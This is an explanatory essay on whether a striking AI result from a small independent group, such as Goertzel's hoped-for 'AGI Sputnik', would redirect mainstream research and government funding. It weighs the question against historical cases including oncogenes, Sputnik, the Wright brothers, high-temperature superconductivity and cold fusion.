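# Whether AI advances by small independent groups redirect mainstream research and government funding

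## What is being claimed, and what would count as redirection?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Some of the people trying to build it work in small independent groups, meaning teams that have few people and little money by the standards of their field and are not directed by a leading company or a large state programme. A recurring hope in such groups is that one striking result would persuade established researchers to take up the group's approach, and governments and investors to move money towards it. The most explicit version of this idea comes from Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher who has argued for it since at least 2010.

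Goertzel, Shane Legg, Peter Voss and others also came up with the field's name, "AGI", while looking for a title for a 2005 book, according to TechRadar's *Well the end of aging and death wouldn’t be bad*, though the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the term in 1997. The name distinguishes the field from narrow AI, which is software that handles one kind of task. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* classes AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as narrow because such systems cannot learn new tasks by themselves outside the area their makers defined.

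In October 2010, Goertzel published a budget for building an "AGI toddler", a robot or animated character that could respond sensibly to a request to build something surprising out of blocks (Goertzel, 2010, *What would it take to move rapidly*). He and his co-authors had just finished a 900-page book on CogPrime, a design for a thinking machine, and part of that design already ran in OpenCog, an open-source software framework. He wanted 33 people, most of them programmers, at $130,000 each, or $4.3 million a year. Hardware and an office would raise the annual cost to about $5 million, or $25 million over five years. He thought $10–13 million might be enough in Brazil or China.

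Goertzel didn't have the money, and his explanation of why is the core of the thesis. Wealthy people had told him they would pay if they were confident of success. But a donor who consulted the AI expert at the local university would probably hear that human-level AI was centuries away, and no donor was going to read 900 pages. So he thought the project needed an amazing demonstration, an "AGI Sputnik", named after the Soviet satellite that made the world take space flight seriously. He expected it to attract funding for OpenCog and many other AGI projects. Because the group also needed money to build the demonstration, he planned to develop the toddler as far as existing funds allowed and hope that was far enough.

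Two years later, *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) defined an AGI Sputnik moment as a technological achievement that makes the prospect of useful human-level AGI in the short to medium term "broadly evident to the public and policy makers". The definition doesn't mention small groups or funding. It includes policy makers as possible regulators rather than funders, because the passage is about whether governments could ban AGI research, which the paper argues they could not.

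LessWrong's *AGI Sputnik Moment*, an entry in the wiki of an online forum about rationality and AI, goes further and says the analogy means only that the event convinces non-specialists that AGI is practical, and is not meant to imply government funding. (It traces the term to a 2011 interview, but the 2010 post is earlier.) According to the entry, funding and investment would still flow into AGI built through computer science, which would then overtake rival approaches such as brain simulation.

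These claims differ considerably in strength. Convincing the public that AGI is near is much easier than getting a ministry to fund one particular route to it. The 2012 definition requires only a change in public belief. The stronger claim, that mainstream researchers and governments would move money towards the small group's approach, needs separate evidence.

### OpenCog and the mainstream

Mainstream research means the approaches that most of a field's researchers and funding support at a given time. Goertzel's OpenCog was never part of it. OpenCog combines several kinds of AI in one system: a shared store of knowledge, a reasoning engine that works with probabilities, a method that evolves new solutions by variation and selection, and a mechanism for dividing computing time among them. It can also include neural networks.

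Neural networks are the main part of mainstream AI in 2026. A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers train the network instead of writing its rules by hand. In training, the computer runs the network on examples, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained this way to predict the next piece of a text.

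The amount of calculation this takes is the training compute, and it largely sets what a model costs. For language models a common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (pieces of text processed).

A model with 10 billion parameters that processes a trillion pieces of text takes about 6 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train. Doubling both the parameters and the text quadruples the computation. The computation required is a large part of why the most capable models come from a few companies, the frontier labs, and why a small group can have a good idea but be unable to show that it works at full size. Open-weight models reduce this problem somewhat because their developers publish the trained weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify the model without paying for the original training.

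A small group also needs some way of being believed. Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3, for example, puts an AI system into unfamiliar environments where it must work out the goal without instructions in words. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a model from the frontier lab OpenAI, scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with an adapter that kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next. These results cover only one model on one benchmark, but the difference suggests that a score means little without details of the set-up. Still, a benchmark result is often the cheapest form of demonstration, meaning a public result that people outside the group can check or see for themselves.

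### The forecasts and what became of them

In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", the singularity being the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence. When The New Atlantis (2009) reported on a later talk, he had seven years left, with the caveat that the ten-year estimate had assumed people would really try. The 2010 budget allowed five years for the toddler, but said it might take as few as three or as many as seven or eight. Goertzel wrote that even on the slowest of these schedules, three to five years of funded work would bring dramatic progress that anyone could observe. He was sure that five years' progress would persuade many funders to continue at the same level or higher.

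LittleSis' *Funded by Ben Goertzel*, an entry in a database of links between people and organisations, describes a 2013–14 grant from Hong Kong's Innovation and Technology Fund that paid six programmers to work on OpenCog. The stated purpose was to build toy robots that learn and form emotional bonds. The project therefore received public money without a Sputnik moment, but the money was for a toy and paid for six people rather than 33.

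OpenCog did not produce the event. Goertzel's forecasts are hard to score because they depended on a condition about money or effort, so a defender can attribute a missed date to that condition not being met. This defense has some merit. The 2010 post estimated that about 40% of the CogPrime design existed in code, and explained that paying customers' needs had largely decided which 40%. But a shortage of staff can't fully explain the missed forecasts. According to the same post, Goertzel's earlier company, Webmind, had a 45-person AGI research team working on an earlier form of the design between 1998 and 2001, which is more people than he was asking for in 2010. Webmind's failure to produce AGI doesn't refute the design, since computers were far weaker then and he says the work taught the team a good deal about what not to do, but it does make "33 people and five years" look optimistic.

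By 2026 the world's resources had turned towards AGI, though OpenCog was not the reason. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a debate published by the podcast host Liron Shapira, Goertzel said that the people who control resources were unwilling to try seriously until ChatGPT hit them in the head. Under modern capitalism, he said, people pile money into a technology only after it has been shown to work in practice. In September 2026 he observed in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that worries about AGI now involved senators, foreign ministries and stock markets. That is close to what the 2012 definition describes. By this account, Goertzel was right that a demonstration could move money on a huge scale but did not foresee who would produce that demonstration.

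Goertzel has not given up on the other half. In the debate he kept to about 2029 for human-level AGI, with 2027 or 2032 both possible, and said he thought he could get there before the big companies and the Chinese government. His recruiting post from the same year, *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, is more urgent. It gives 12 to 18 months as one possibility and 36 to 48 as another, and asks experienced managers, researchers and investors to join a new organisation, OpenBGI. He argues that making models larger is no longer worthwhile, because ten times the training compute now brings roughly a twofold improvement on benchmarks, and not in the kinds of generalisation that matter. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 fit badly with that argument, since the benchmark tests how a system handles unfamiliar environments. The AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, published the report of those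 scores.

### Three links

The strong claim is that a small group makes an advance, and that other researchers change course and governments move money because of it. People often treat these three events as one, but any of them can happen without the others. ChatGPT is an obvious example, since it was a large company's product that had the effect on research and funding that Goertzel had expected from a toddler robot.

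Considering each link separately also helps prevent overconfidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small group has a one in ten chance of making a major advance in some period, that researchers would then change course half the time, and that governments would follow them half the time. The whole sequence has a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, although no single link looks far-fetched. Public money could also move without the middle link, because ministers can react to headlines while researchers are still unconvinced.

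Usually, though, researchers help decide who gets public money. In most democracies the legislature votes a total for each research agency, sometimes with instructions about how to spend it, and the agency divides the total among programmes. A programme manager, an official who chooses which topics and teams to support, then invites proposals. In many agencies, panels of other researchers score these proposals, a step called peer review. Peer review brings in expertise, but it also means that people who mostly work on the fashionable approach judge proposals built on unfashionable ones. Some agencies let programme managers overrule the panels or do without them, so persuading one official there may be enough to get funding.

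Officials commonly start drafting a budget a year or more before the money is available, and a multi-year programme commits funds for years afterwards. A spending announcement made a few weeks after a famous result is therefore more likely to be an earlier plan, reworded to mention the result, than a response to it.

### Redirection and growth

Redirection means money or effort moving to a line of research when it would otherwise have gone elsewhere. It is easy to confuse with growth in the total. Take an agency that spends $100 million a year on AI, $90 million of it on an established approach and $10 million on a new one. A small group then publishes a striking result with the new approach. The next budget might look like any of these (in millions of dollars):

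| Next budget | Established approach | New approach | Total | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70 | 30 | 100 | Redirection of 20 |
| B | 180 | 20 | 200 | Growth only; the shares are unchanged |
| C | 110 | 40 | 150 | Growth and redirection together |

In budget B, funding for the new approach doubled, but no money was redirected to it. Budget C is harder to judge. If the extra $50 million had been divided according to the old shares, the new approach would have received $15 million. It received $40 million, so it gained $25 million that would otherwise have gone to the established approach. Redirection of this kind is easy to miss because funding for the established approach also grew, so nobody working on it had a cut to complain about.

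The calculation depends on a guess about what would have happened without the result. Assuming that the old budget shares would have continued is convenient but often wrong. The agency may already have planned to spend $40 million on the new approach, in which case the result changed nothing. If the legislature took the extra $50 million from cancer research, money also moved into AI as a whole, regardless of how the agency split its budget between the two approaches.

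The first of three tests for any historical case is whether the government had already planned the decision before the advance. Earlier budget requests, strategies and committee reports usually settle this better than ministers' later statements, because officials can cite a recent, famous event to justify something they already wanted.

The next question is whether the money went to the new approach or just to the subject. A government that reacts to a cheap and clever result by buying more computers for the established approach has responded to the result without being persuaded to switch approaches.

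The last test is whether the group that made the advance benefited. Often it may not have, even where the money is real. Displacement means that funding goes to the topic a small group opened up but bypasses the group or its approach. This may not matter much for a field's progress, but it mattered to Goertzel in 2010 because his Sputnik was meant to get OpenCog funded.

Goertzel's own recent history shows that a case can fit one test without fitting the others. In the OpenBGI post, he notes that the Astera Institute, a private foundation, has committed more than $1 billion to an AGI research programme under Dileep George, who earlier founded the AI company Vicarious. He writes that Astera's mission statement reads almost like a paraphrase of what he and his OpenCog colleagues were arguing 15 to 20 years before. If he is right about the resemblance, the content partly fits. The recipient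 does not, because the programme belongs to someone else. The timing can't be tested, because OpenCog never had the demonstration that was supposed to cause the funding decision. The money also doesn't come from a government.

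## How can one group's result change what others fund?

Goertzel's Sputnik was meant to attract money by giving funders confidence in OpenCog. A result can redirect funding in at least five other ways. Other researchers may join in because the result is cheap to repeat. Large organisations can hire the people who produced it or buy their company. Young scientists can take up the topic because it is good for their careers. An official can champion it inside a funding agency, and a government can pay for it because a rival country seems to be ahead. Several of these can influence people who have no firm opinion about whether the approach is right.

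### Changing a funder's mind

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a funder gives a new approach a 5% chance of beating the established one and will switch if that chance rises above 30%. A small group then publishes a result that is ten times likelier if the approach works than if it doesn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the funder's new estimate:

new odds = old odds × (how many times likelier the result is if the approach works)

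The odds are the chance that the approach works divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 5% chance gives odds of 5/95, or about 0.053. Multiplying those odds by ten gives 0.53, which corresponds to a chance of about 34%, and the funder switches.

This calculation assumes the reported result is correct. Suppose the factor of ten came from a 20% chance of getting such a result if the approach works and a 2% chance if it doesn't. Now add a 7% chance, in either case, that the group would report the result by mistake, for example because test questions had leaked into its training data. The report is then 27% likely if the approach works and 9% likely if it doesn't, so the factor drops to three and the funding doesn't move. An independent replication that multiplied the odds by five would be enough to move it.

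| What the funder has seen | Factor | Odds | Chance that the approach works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | – | 0.05 | 5% |
| The result, fully trusted | 10 | 0.53 | 34% |
| The result, with doubts | 3 | 0.16 | 14% |
| The result with doubts, then a replication | 3 × 5 | 0.79 | 44% |

A failed replication that counted fivefold in the other direction would leave the funder at about 3%, lower than before the group published anything.

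A more spectacular result would hardly raise the funder's estimate. Even if a failing approach could never produce such a result without a mistake, the 7% chance of a mistake would keep the factor below four and the estimate at about 17%. This is a problem for the idea of an AGI Sputnik, because a small group may gain more from making a modest result easy to check than from producing a spectacular one.

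The example assumes a 30% threshold, but a funder who has paid for laboratories, trained staff and multi-year grants in the old approach would want better odds before abandoning it. At a threshold of 50%, even the replicated result would not be enough. The example also assumes that one person decides. On a committee, a member who started at 1% would only reach about 13% after the same result and replication, and could reasonably vote no. There is also some evidence that reviewers mark down novel proposals. Prestige also affects the estimate. If the funder thinks a famous laboratory has only a 1% chance of making such a mistake, the same result has a factor of seven and raises the estimate to 27% instead of 14%.

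### Letting others join cheaply

A laboratory that repeats a result to check it has also learned the method and bought the equipment, so it can continue the work at little extra expense. Researchers try to replicate a result when doing so looks quick and the potential benefit looks large. High costs, missing details, or a technique that only a few people can perform discourage them. Ease of replication is part of why high-temperature superconductivity spread through physics and cold fusion did not. In AI, open weights let outsiders check what a model can do, but checking a claim about a new training method may take more compute than they can afford.

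Cancer research in the 1970s and 1980s shows in detail how a field becomes easier to enter. In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), the sociologist Joan Fujimura used interviews and laboratory observations to study why so many people with different training had taken up the oncogene theory. The theory held that certain normal genes can turn into genes that cause cancer. Testing it required recombinant DNA techniques, methods for cutting, joining and copying DNA.

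At first these techniques took rare skill. Separating pieces of DNA by length with a centrifuge required "golden hands", and few researchers attempted it until manufacturers sold equipment for an easier method. By 1982 Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory had published a manual of recipes. Researchers could order enzymes by post, as well as probes, which are short pieces of DNA used to find a particular gene. One oncogene laboratory received so many requests for its probes that a technician worked full time making and sending them. Eventually the laboratory gave its stocks to a non-profit supplier, which charged only for maintenance and shipping.

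Fujimura calls the combination of theory and tools a standardised package. The theory raised questions that mattered to people outside molecular biology, and the tools let an ordinary laboratory answer some of them within a short grant. OpenCog offered part of such a package, since its code was open source. But a newcomer would probably have had to understand much of a 900-page design before doing anything useful with the code.

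### Careers and bandwagons

Fujimura defines a scientific bandwagon as large numbers of people, laboratories and organisations committing their resources to one approach to a problem. Students and new faculty are the easiest to recruit because they need papers and grants within a few years. Most oncogene researchers were publishing between two and fifteen papers a year. One graduate student moved from cellular immunology to oncogenes after his professor told him, "There's the funding, go for it." He reasoned that he could change later if the work turned out not to be significant.

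Established researchers were harder to win over. They changed direction when their own work had reached a dead end, or when the opportunity clearly justified retraining and re-equipping. By 1984, according to Fujimura, the movement had enough jobs, grants and suppliers behind it that people joined mainly because others had, which she calls a snowball effect.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, listed 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 projects worth $103.2 million in 1987. Some of this increase may be relabelling, because the NIH only created the category in 1983 and applicants had an incentive to use a fashionable word. A broader category, genetic manipulation in cancer research, is less open to that objection, and it grew about twelvefold, from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987.

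At least some of the money for oncogene research came from other lines of work, since a fast-growing topic has to draw money from other research when the total budget is nearly flat. In 1983 Vincent DeVita, the director of the National Cancer Institute (NCI), part of the NIH, expected little or no budget growth and said that some other research would have to go. He had already cut chemotherapy research by about 30% over six years. He gave scientific reasons for that cut, and it began before the oncogene boom, so oncogenes can't account for all of it.

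This mechanism fails for slow approaches. A tumour virologist told Fujimura that funders would refuse any project that didn't promise progress within five years. A senior investigator complained that young scientists therefore avoided hard fundamental problems and made small additions to well-studied ones. An approach to AGI that needs a decade of engineering before it produces a publishable result would have the same difficulty, whatever its merits.

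The oncogene researchers were not a small independent group. Many of the virologists among them had worked under a federal programme that cost almost $1 billion, and the new DNA techniques came from places like Harvard and Stanford. Fujimura also studied only one field in one country and left open whether packages of this kind matter as much elsewhere.

### Hiring and acquisition

An organisation that wants a new method can also bring in people who already know it. Its leaders may do this because published papers leave out much of the necessary skill, or because they fear being late. Memorial Sloan-Kettering, the largest American cancer centre, moved from immunology to molecular biology under a new head, Paul Marks, who replaced the old leadership with molecular biologists. Drug companies invested in oncogenes before there was a product to sell. A research director at Hoffmann-La Roche said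 that anyone interested in such products had to join the race.

A large company can buy the group that produced the result. The usual example in AI is Google's purchase of the company formed by the makers of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. A purchase can give a small group's approach far more computing power than the group could have bought, but it also ends the group's independence, and the new owner may assign the team to something else. The sale may not happen if the founders refuse, the price is too high, or the buyer's management sees the method as a threat to its existing projects.

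### Officials who champion a topic

*The National Science Foundation*, George Mazuzan's short history of the US agency that funds much basic research, describes the agency's programme officers as front-line decision-makers. They always had more good proposals than they could fund, and often had to choose between proposals that seemed equally good. An officer making such a choice can help a new topic without overruling anybody.

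Officials have their own reasons for taking up a topic. When oncogenes appeared, the NCI was under attack over its Virus Cancer Program, which had looked for viruses behind human cancers with little success. A review committee had been extremely critical of the program in 1974, and the institute's leaders broke it up in 1980. Because the oncogene theory had grown partly out of that work, DeVita could present it as a return on the investment. The theory was also easy to explain. He told Fujimura that nobody in Congress understood the term "molecular genetics", but that congressmen paid attention when he pointed at one of them and said that the two of them had genes believed to cause cancer.

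DeVita ran an institute, so he had much more power than an ordinary programme manager. A more junior champion can lose the argument with a superior, have no spare budget, or leave the agency before the grants go out, so funding that depends on one enthusiast is easily lost even though it is easy to start.

### Policy windows

Even a determined official usually needs a moment when politicians are paying attention. John Kingdon, an American political scientist, gave the best-known account of such moments in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. As Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, summarise it, policy changes markedly only when three separate streams meet during a brief window of opportunity:

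- Policy makers are paying attention to a problem, which they do for very few problems and seldom for long.
- A workable proposal already exists.
- Policy makers have a motive and an opportunity to adopt it, which can depend on the public mood, interest groups or a change of government.

The streams move at different speeds, since attention can shift in a day but a proposal takes years to become acceptable. Kingdon calls this process "softening up" in passages that the University of Utah's *Garbage Can* reproduces. Specialists float ideas, draft bills, amend them after criticism and float them again. Advocates, known as policy entrepreneurs, therefore prepare solutions and wait for a problem to attach them to. Kingdon compares them to surfers waiting for a big wave. Policy entrepreneurs are mostly well-connected insiders, which small independent groups usually are not. Most windows close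 before anyone has used them, according to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016).

A striking AI result could create an opportunity for new government funding, but the group that produced it might get none of the money. Unless somebody in government already has a proposal for that group's approach, the money is likely to go to whichever proposal is ready.

Cairney and Jones note that Kingdon's account is flexible enough to fit nearly any place, time or policy, and that most studies based on it use it superficially. This flexibility weakens it as an explanation, because after a policy has passed, it is easy to find an earlier draft and call it the waiting solution. The account is more useful for deciding what to look for in the records than for predicting when a policy window will open.

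### Sputnik and national rivalry

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The American response is a good example of a policy window and of how much rivalry between states can add to one, as presidents and legislators act because they fear falling behind an opponent. According to DocsTeach, a teaching site of the US National Archives, President Eisenhower almost immediately called a meeting with defence officials and scientists. They were concerned about increasing competition with the Soviet Union in high technology, rather than any great scientific advance in the satellite itself. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States.

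New institutions followed within a year. The government created the Advanced Research Projects Agency, a military research funder now called DARPA, on 7 February 1958, according to DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise*. Eisenhower signed the law creating the space agency NASA in July. The National Defense Education Act, passed the same year, paid for student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages.

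Much of the support for a federal education law predated Sputnik. Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate committee responsible for education, recalls how the law came about in an interview, *The National Defense Education Act* (Senate Historical Office, 1983). *Sputnik Spurs Passage of the National Defense Education Act* (Srigyan, 2021) reports, from the Senate's history page, that the Senate had passed education bills in each of the three previous Congresses and that all of them had died in the House of Representatives. Business groups opposed federal involvement in local schools, and disputes over race and religion helped defeat the bills.

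After the launch, McClure wrote to the committee's chairman, Lister Hill, that this was their opportunity. The staff asked scientific societies across the country what was needed and had a bill by January. McClure says he invented the "God-awful title", which tied education to defence and so made the bill hard to attack. He gave this account 25 years later and was proud of his part, but he concedes that somebody else would probably have had the idea within a week.

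McClure says the proposal's main aims before Sputnik had been new school buildings and better pay for teachers. The version that passed mostly provided aid for students and for subjects with some connection to competing with the Soviet Union.

The budget figures below are in millions of dollars and come from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*. Fiscal years then began in July of the previous calendar year, so fiscal 1959 was the first full budget year after the launch.

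| Fiscal year | NSF | NASA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1956 | 16 | – |
| 1957 | 39 | – |
| 1958 | 50 | – |
| 1959 | 133 | 331 |
| 1960 | 159 | 524 |
| 1961 | 175 | 964 |
| 1965 | 416 | 5,250 |
| 1968 | 500 | 4,587 |

NSF's funding grew 2.7-fold in 1959, but it had already grown 2.4-fold in 1957, before anyone had heard of Sputnik. Had NSF's funding grown by 28% in 1959, as it did in 1958, it would have reached about $63 million, which leaves about $69 million to credit to Sputnik. Had it repeated the growth of 1957, it would have reached about $120 million, leaving only $13 million. The larger estimate is probably closer, because few agencies more than double their budget repeatedly and because Mazuzan says that NSF's appropriation had levelled off at $40 million in 1958. (NSF's table has a higher figure for that year.)

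Mazuzan nevertheless stresses that much was already under way. In June 1957, for instance, NSF had recommended cautious federal support for university research facilities. He writes that Sputnik "merely" pushed the government faster along that course.

NASA's response was larger, but most of it came later. In 1959 the Defense Department still spent more on space than NASA did. NASA's budget rose more than fivefold between 1961 and 1965, and Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute, attributes its mid-1960s spending mainly to the effort to land a crew on the Moon. That effort was a separate decision, though part of the same rivalry.

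Rivalry has little effect when a government feels safely ahead or doesn't associate the result with an opponent. It also tends to direct money to domestic institutions, whoever made the advance. Sputnik was a project of the Soviet state, not a small independent group, and Congress responded by funding American laboratories, universities and students to compete with the Soviets. The precedent that Goertzel borrowed is therefore less encouraging for a small AI group than its name suggests.

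## What happened after surprising results in other sciences?

The Wright brothers are a closer match than Sputnik for the kind of group Goertzel had in mind. They can also be compared with someone the US government was paying to solve the same problem.

### The Wright brothers and Samuel Langley

Wilbur and Orville Wright owned a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, and worked on flight when business was slow, later with help from a mechanic, Charlie Taylor. *Winning Without Subsidies* (Grinder and Cooper, 2017), citing the historian David McCullough, reports that they spent less than $1,000 developing their aeroplane. Samuel Langley, a respected astronomer who headed the Smithsonian Institution, flew a steam-powered model in 1896. Two years later the US Army's Board of Ordnance and Fortification, which investigated new weapons, agreed to pay him $25,000 for a version that could carry a man, and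 another $25,000 if he made progress. A private source added $20,000, so he had about 70 times as much money as the Wrights.

According to the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have*, Langley believed he only needed to enlarge his model aircraft. The Wrights thought the unsolved problem was control, and they worked on it with a kite and then three gliders. When the 1901 glider produced less lift than the published tables predicted, they concluded that a constant engineers had trusted for nearly 150 years should be about 0.0033 instead of 0.005. Calculated lift is proportional to that constant, so the old value overstated lift by about half. They then built a wind tunnel from a wooden trough and a fan and tested 38 model wings in it.

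Langley's full-size airplane fell into the Potomac in October 1903 and again on 8 December. Nine days later, at Kitty Hawk in North Carolina, Orville Wright flew 120 feet and his brother Wilbur flew 852 feet. By October 1905 they could fly 24 miles in 38 minutes.

Hardly anyone believed that the Wright brothers had flown. About a dozen reporters came to a field near Dayton in May 1904, but the weather prevented any flying. The two or three who came back the next day saw the machine travel 60 feet on a faulty engine. In October 1905 the brothers stopped flying for almost three years because they had no patent yet and feared being copied. French aviators assumed they were bluffing. On 8 August 1908, nearly five years after the first flight, Wilbur flew near Le Mans in front of a small crowd and convinced them within a few minutes. Ernest Archdeacon, one of the Wrights' harshest critics, publicly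 made amends, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Things Are Looking Up*.

The US government was just as hard to convince. Fred Kelly's biography, *The Wright Brothers*, prints the correspondence. In January 1905 the brothers offered their machine to the government through their congressman. The Army board that handled the offer replied with a stock paragraph refusing to fund the development of flying machines, though the brothers hadn't asked for funding. In October they offered a contract under which the Army would accept the machine only after successful trial flights. On 24 October, 19 days after the Wrights had flown 24 miles, the board decided to take no further action until somebody produced a machine that could fly horizontally and carry an operator.

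The board had some excuse, because it had just spent $50,000 on Langley, one of the best-known scientists in the country, and got nothing that flew. *The United States Army Air Arm*, an Air Force history, suggests that its members probably had Langley in mind when they turned the Wrights away. If so, the government's earlier spending on flight made it harder for the Wrights to win support. The Wrights also refused to demonstrate their machine until a buyer had signed a deal. They exchanged 24 letters with the British in 1905 and 1906, but the War Office wanted its attaché to see a flight first, and in December 1906 the British decided not to buy.

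In the spring of 1907, the Wright brothers planned a public surprise much like the launch of Sputnik. They would put floats on their airplane, fly it unannounced over a naval review that President Theodore Roosevelt was due to attend on the Virginia coast, and disappear. They damaged the propellers during a trial on the river at Dayton, then a dam broke, and they gave up the plan.

Personal contact finally persuaded the Army. Members of the Aero Club of America told Roosevelt about the Wrights' invention, and he had the War Department reopen its correspondence with them. Lieutenant Frank Lahm, who had met the Wrights in France, wrote to his commander that it would be unfortunate if the US Army were not the first to acquire an American invention. In December 1907 Wilbur explained the machine to the board in person and offered one for $25,000, having earlier asked for $100,000. The Army then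 published a specification based largely on what the Wrights had said they could do, and newspapers attacked the Army for demanding the impossible.

The Army received 41 proposals, of which three met its terms. The Wrights' bid was the highest of the three, and the board had only enough money for the other two, so officers got Roosevelt's approval to use $25,000 from a fund left over from the war with Spain. The Army and the Wrights signed a contract on 10 February 1908, just over four years after the first flight. Neither of the cheaper bidders delivered an aeroplane. A crash in September 1908 killed the Wrights' passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, and the Army gave the Wrights another year. It accepted their aeroplane in August 1909 and paid $30,000, including a bonus for speed.

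This money reached the small group and paid for its approach, but it bought only one aeroplane and the training of two pilots. A private French syndicate had already promised the Wrights 500,000 francs, about $100,000. Rivalry with other countries didn't speed up the US government much either. *The United States Army Buys Its First Aeroplane, 1909* (Bradsher, 2019) quotes the Army's Chief Signal Officer complaining that every first-class power except the United States was building an air fleet. Congress first appropriated money for military aviation, $125,000, in March 1911. The Army ordered five aircraft with it, and the first came from the Wrights' competitor Glenn Curtiss, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Army Buys New Airplanes*. *America's Air Fleet*, a 1917 newspaper article, puts total US Army aviation appropriations from 1908 to March 1916 at less than $1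 million.

### High-temperature superconductivity

A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature. At the start of 1986, the highest such temperature known was about 23 kelvins (−250 °C), a record that had stood for more than a decade. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's research laboratory near Zurich, then found a copper oxide ceramic that began to lose its resistance at around 35 kelvins. The group was small, just two people with ordinary laboratory equipment. They had chosen the topic themselves, but they were not very independent, because they worked for what was then the world's largest computer company.

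Bednorz and Müller's paper on superconductivity in ceramics came out in September 1986 and attracted little notice at first. In December, researchers from the University of Tokyo announced at a meeting in Boston that they had confirmed the result. Rowell (1991), in *High-Temperature Superconductivity*, calls the frenetic year that followed unique in the history of science. The ceramics were easy to make from mixed powders in a furnace, so laboratories everywhere could join in. Early in 1987, groups in Houston and Alabama achieved superconductivity at 93 kelvins, which mattered commercially because liquid nitrogen, a cheap coolant, boils at 77. Bednorz and Müller won the Nobel Prize in Physics that autumn.

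American officials saw Japan's trade ministry as the main competition. The ministry had a study group meeting by 14 April 1987, but it could not move money as quickly. Shoji Tanaka, the professor whose Tokyo group had confirmed the discovery, told The Scientist that the year's budget had been fixed the previous December (*U.S. Fears Overblown, Japan Says*). In January 1988 Japan founded a national superconductivity centre and put Tanaka in charge of its laboratory.

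President Reagan announced an eleven-point plan on 28 July 1987, at a federal conference on commercial uses of superconductors. According to a White House fact sheet, *The President's Superconductivity Initiative* (1987), the plan was meant to promote research and prepare the United States to turn the results into products. *Washington holds first federal conference on commercial applications of superconductivity* reported that it included research centres, quick grants and $150 million over three years through the Defense Department. Congress followed with the *National Superconductivity and Competitiveness Act of 1988*, which became law that November and required a five-year national plan.

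*After the Breakthrough* (Nowotny and Felt, 1997), a book about how the field emerged, describes a cooling-down phase after the excitement of early 1987 that prepared the way for national research programmes. The gap was short in the United States, where Reagan spoke only four months after the field's most famous meeting. No government could have planned these programmes before the discovery, because nobody had expected superconductivity in such a material.

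High-temperature superconductivity is the clearest example of redirection among the five cases, although the sums were modest. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, put federal spending on it at about $95 million for 1988, or roughly 0.16% of the $60 billion that the government spent on research and development. The Department of Defense planned to fit its $150 million into the President's budget without asking for more. Goodwin reported in *Physics Today* in 1987 that some scientists feared the civilian agencies would take the money from other research that was already short of it. Virtually all the federal money for the subject did come out of existing programmes.

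Most of the money went to American institutions that had not made the discovery. Almost half of the 1988 total was for defence research, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Superconductivity Research Faulted*. The Energy Department set up research centres at three of its laboratories, Argonne, Berkeley and Ames. Texas paid for a centre at the University of Houston under Paul Chu, who had led the Houston group. Chu and Tanaka both ended up running institutions, so confirming or extending someone else's discovery early was a good way to benefit from it. The programmes still funded work on the same kind of ceramics that Bednorz and Müller had found, so the approach itself did not suffer.

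### Cold fusion

Stanley Pons of the University of Utah and Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton were established electrochemists but outsiders in nuclear physics. They had spent about $100,000 of their own money by the time the University of Utah called a press conference on 23 March 1989. They said that when they passed a current through heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen called deuterium, the palladium electrode gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. They attributed the heat to deuterium nuclei fusing inside the metal. If so, a device that fitted on a laboratory bench was doing what physicists had spent decades and billions of dollars trying to do with very hot gas.

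Physicists could check part of the claim with arithmetic. Each ordinary fusion of two deuterium nuclei releases about 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules, and about half of them also release a neutron. So

neutrons per second for one watt ≈ ½ × 1 ÷ (6 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 8 × 10¹¹.

Pons and Fleischmann reported several watts of heat from their cold fusion experiment but only tens of thousands of neutrons a second. Ordinary deuterium fusion producing that much heat would emit enough neutrons to endanger anybody working nearby. Either they had found a new kind of nuclear reaction that produced almost no neutrons, or their heat measurement was wrong.

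The materials were cheap and the idea was simple, so hundreds of laboratories tried the experiment. Some reported success, including a group at Texas A&M University that measured extra heat. A group at Georgia Tech reported neutrons but withdrew the result within days, after finding that its detector responded to heat. On 1 May, at a physics meeting in Baltimore, a well-equipped team from the California Institute of Technology reported finding neither extra heat nor any sign of fusion. Harwell, the British nuclear laboratory, gave up in June after one of the most careful attempts anywhere, which Fleischmann had helped it begin.

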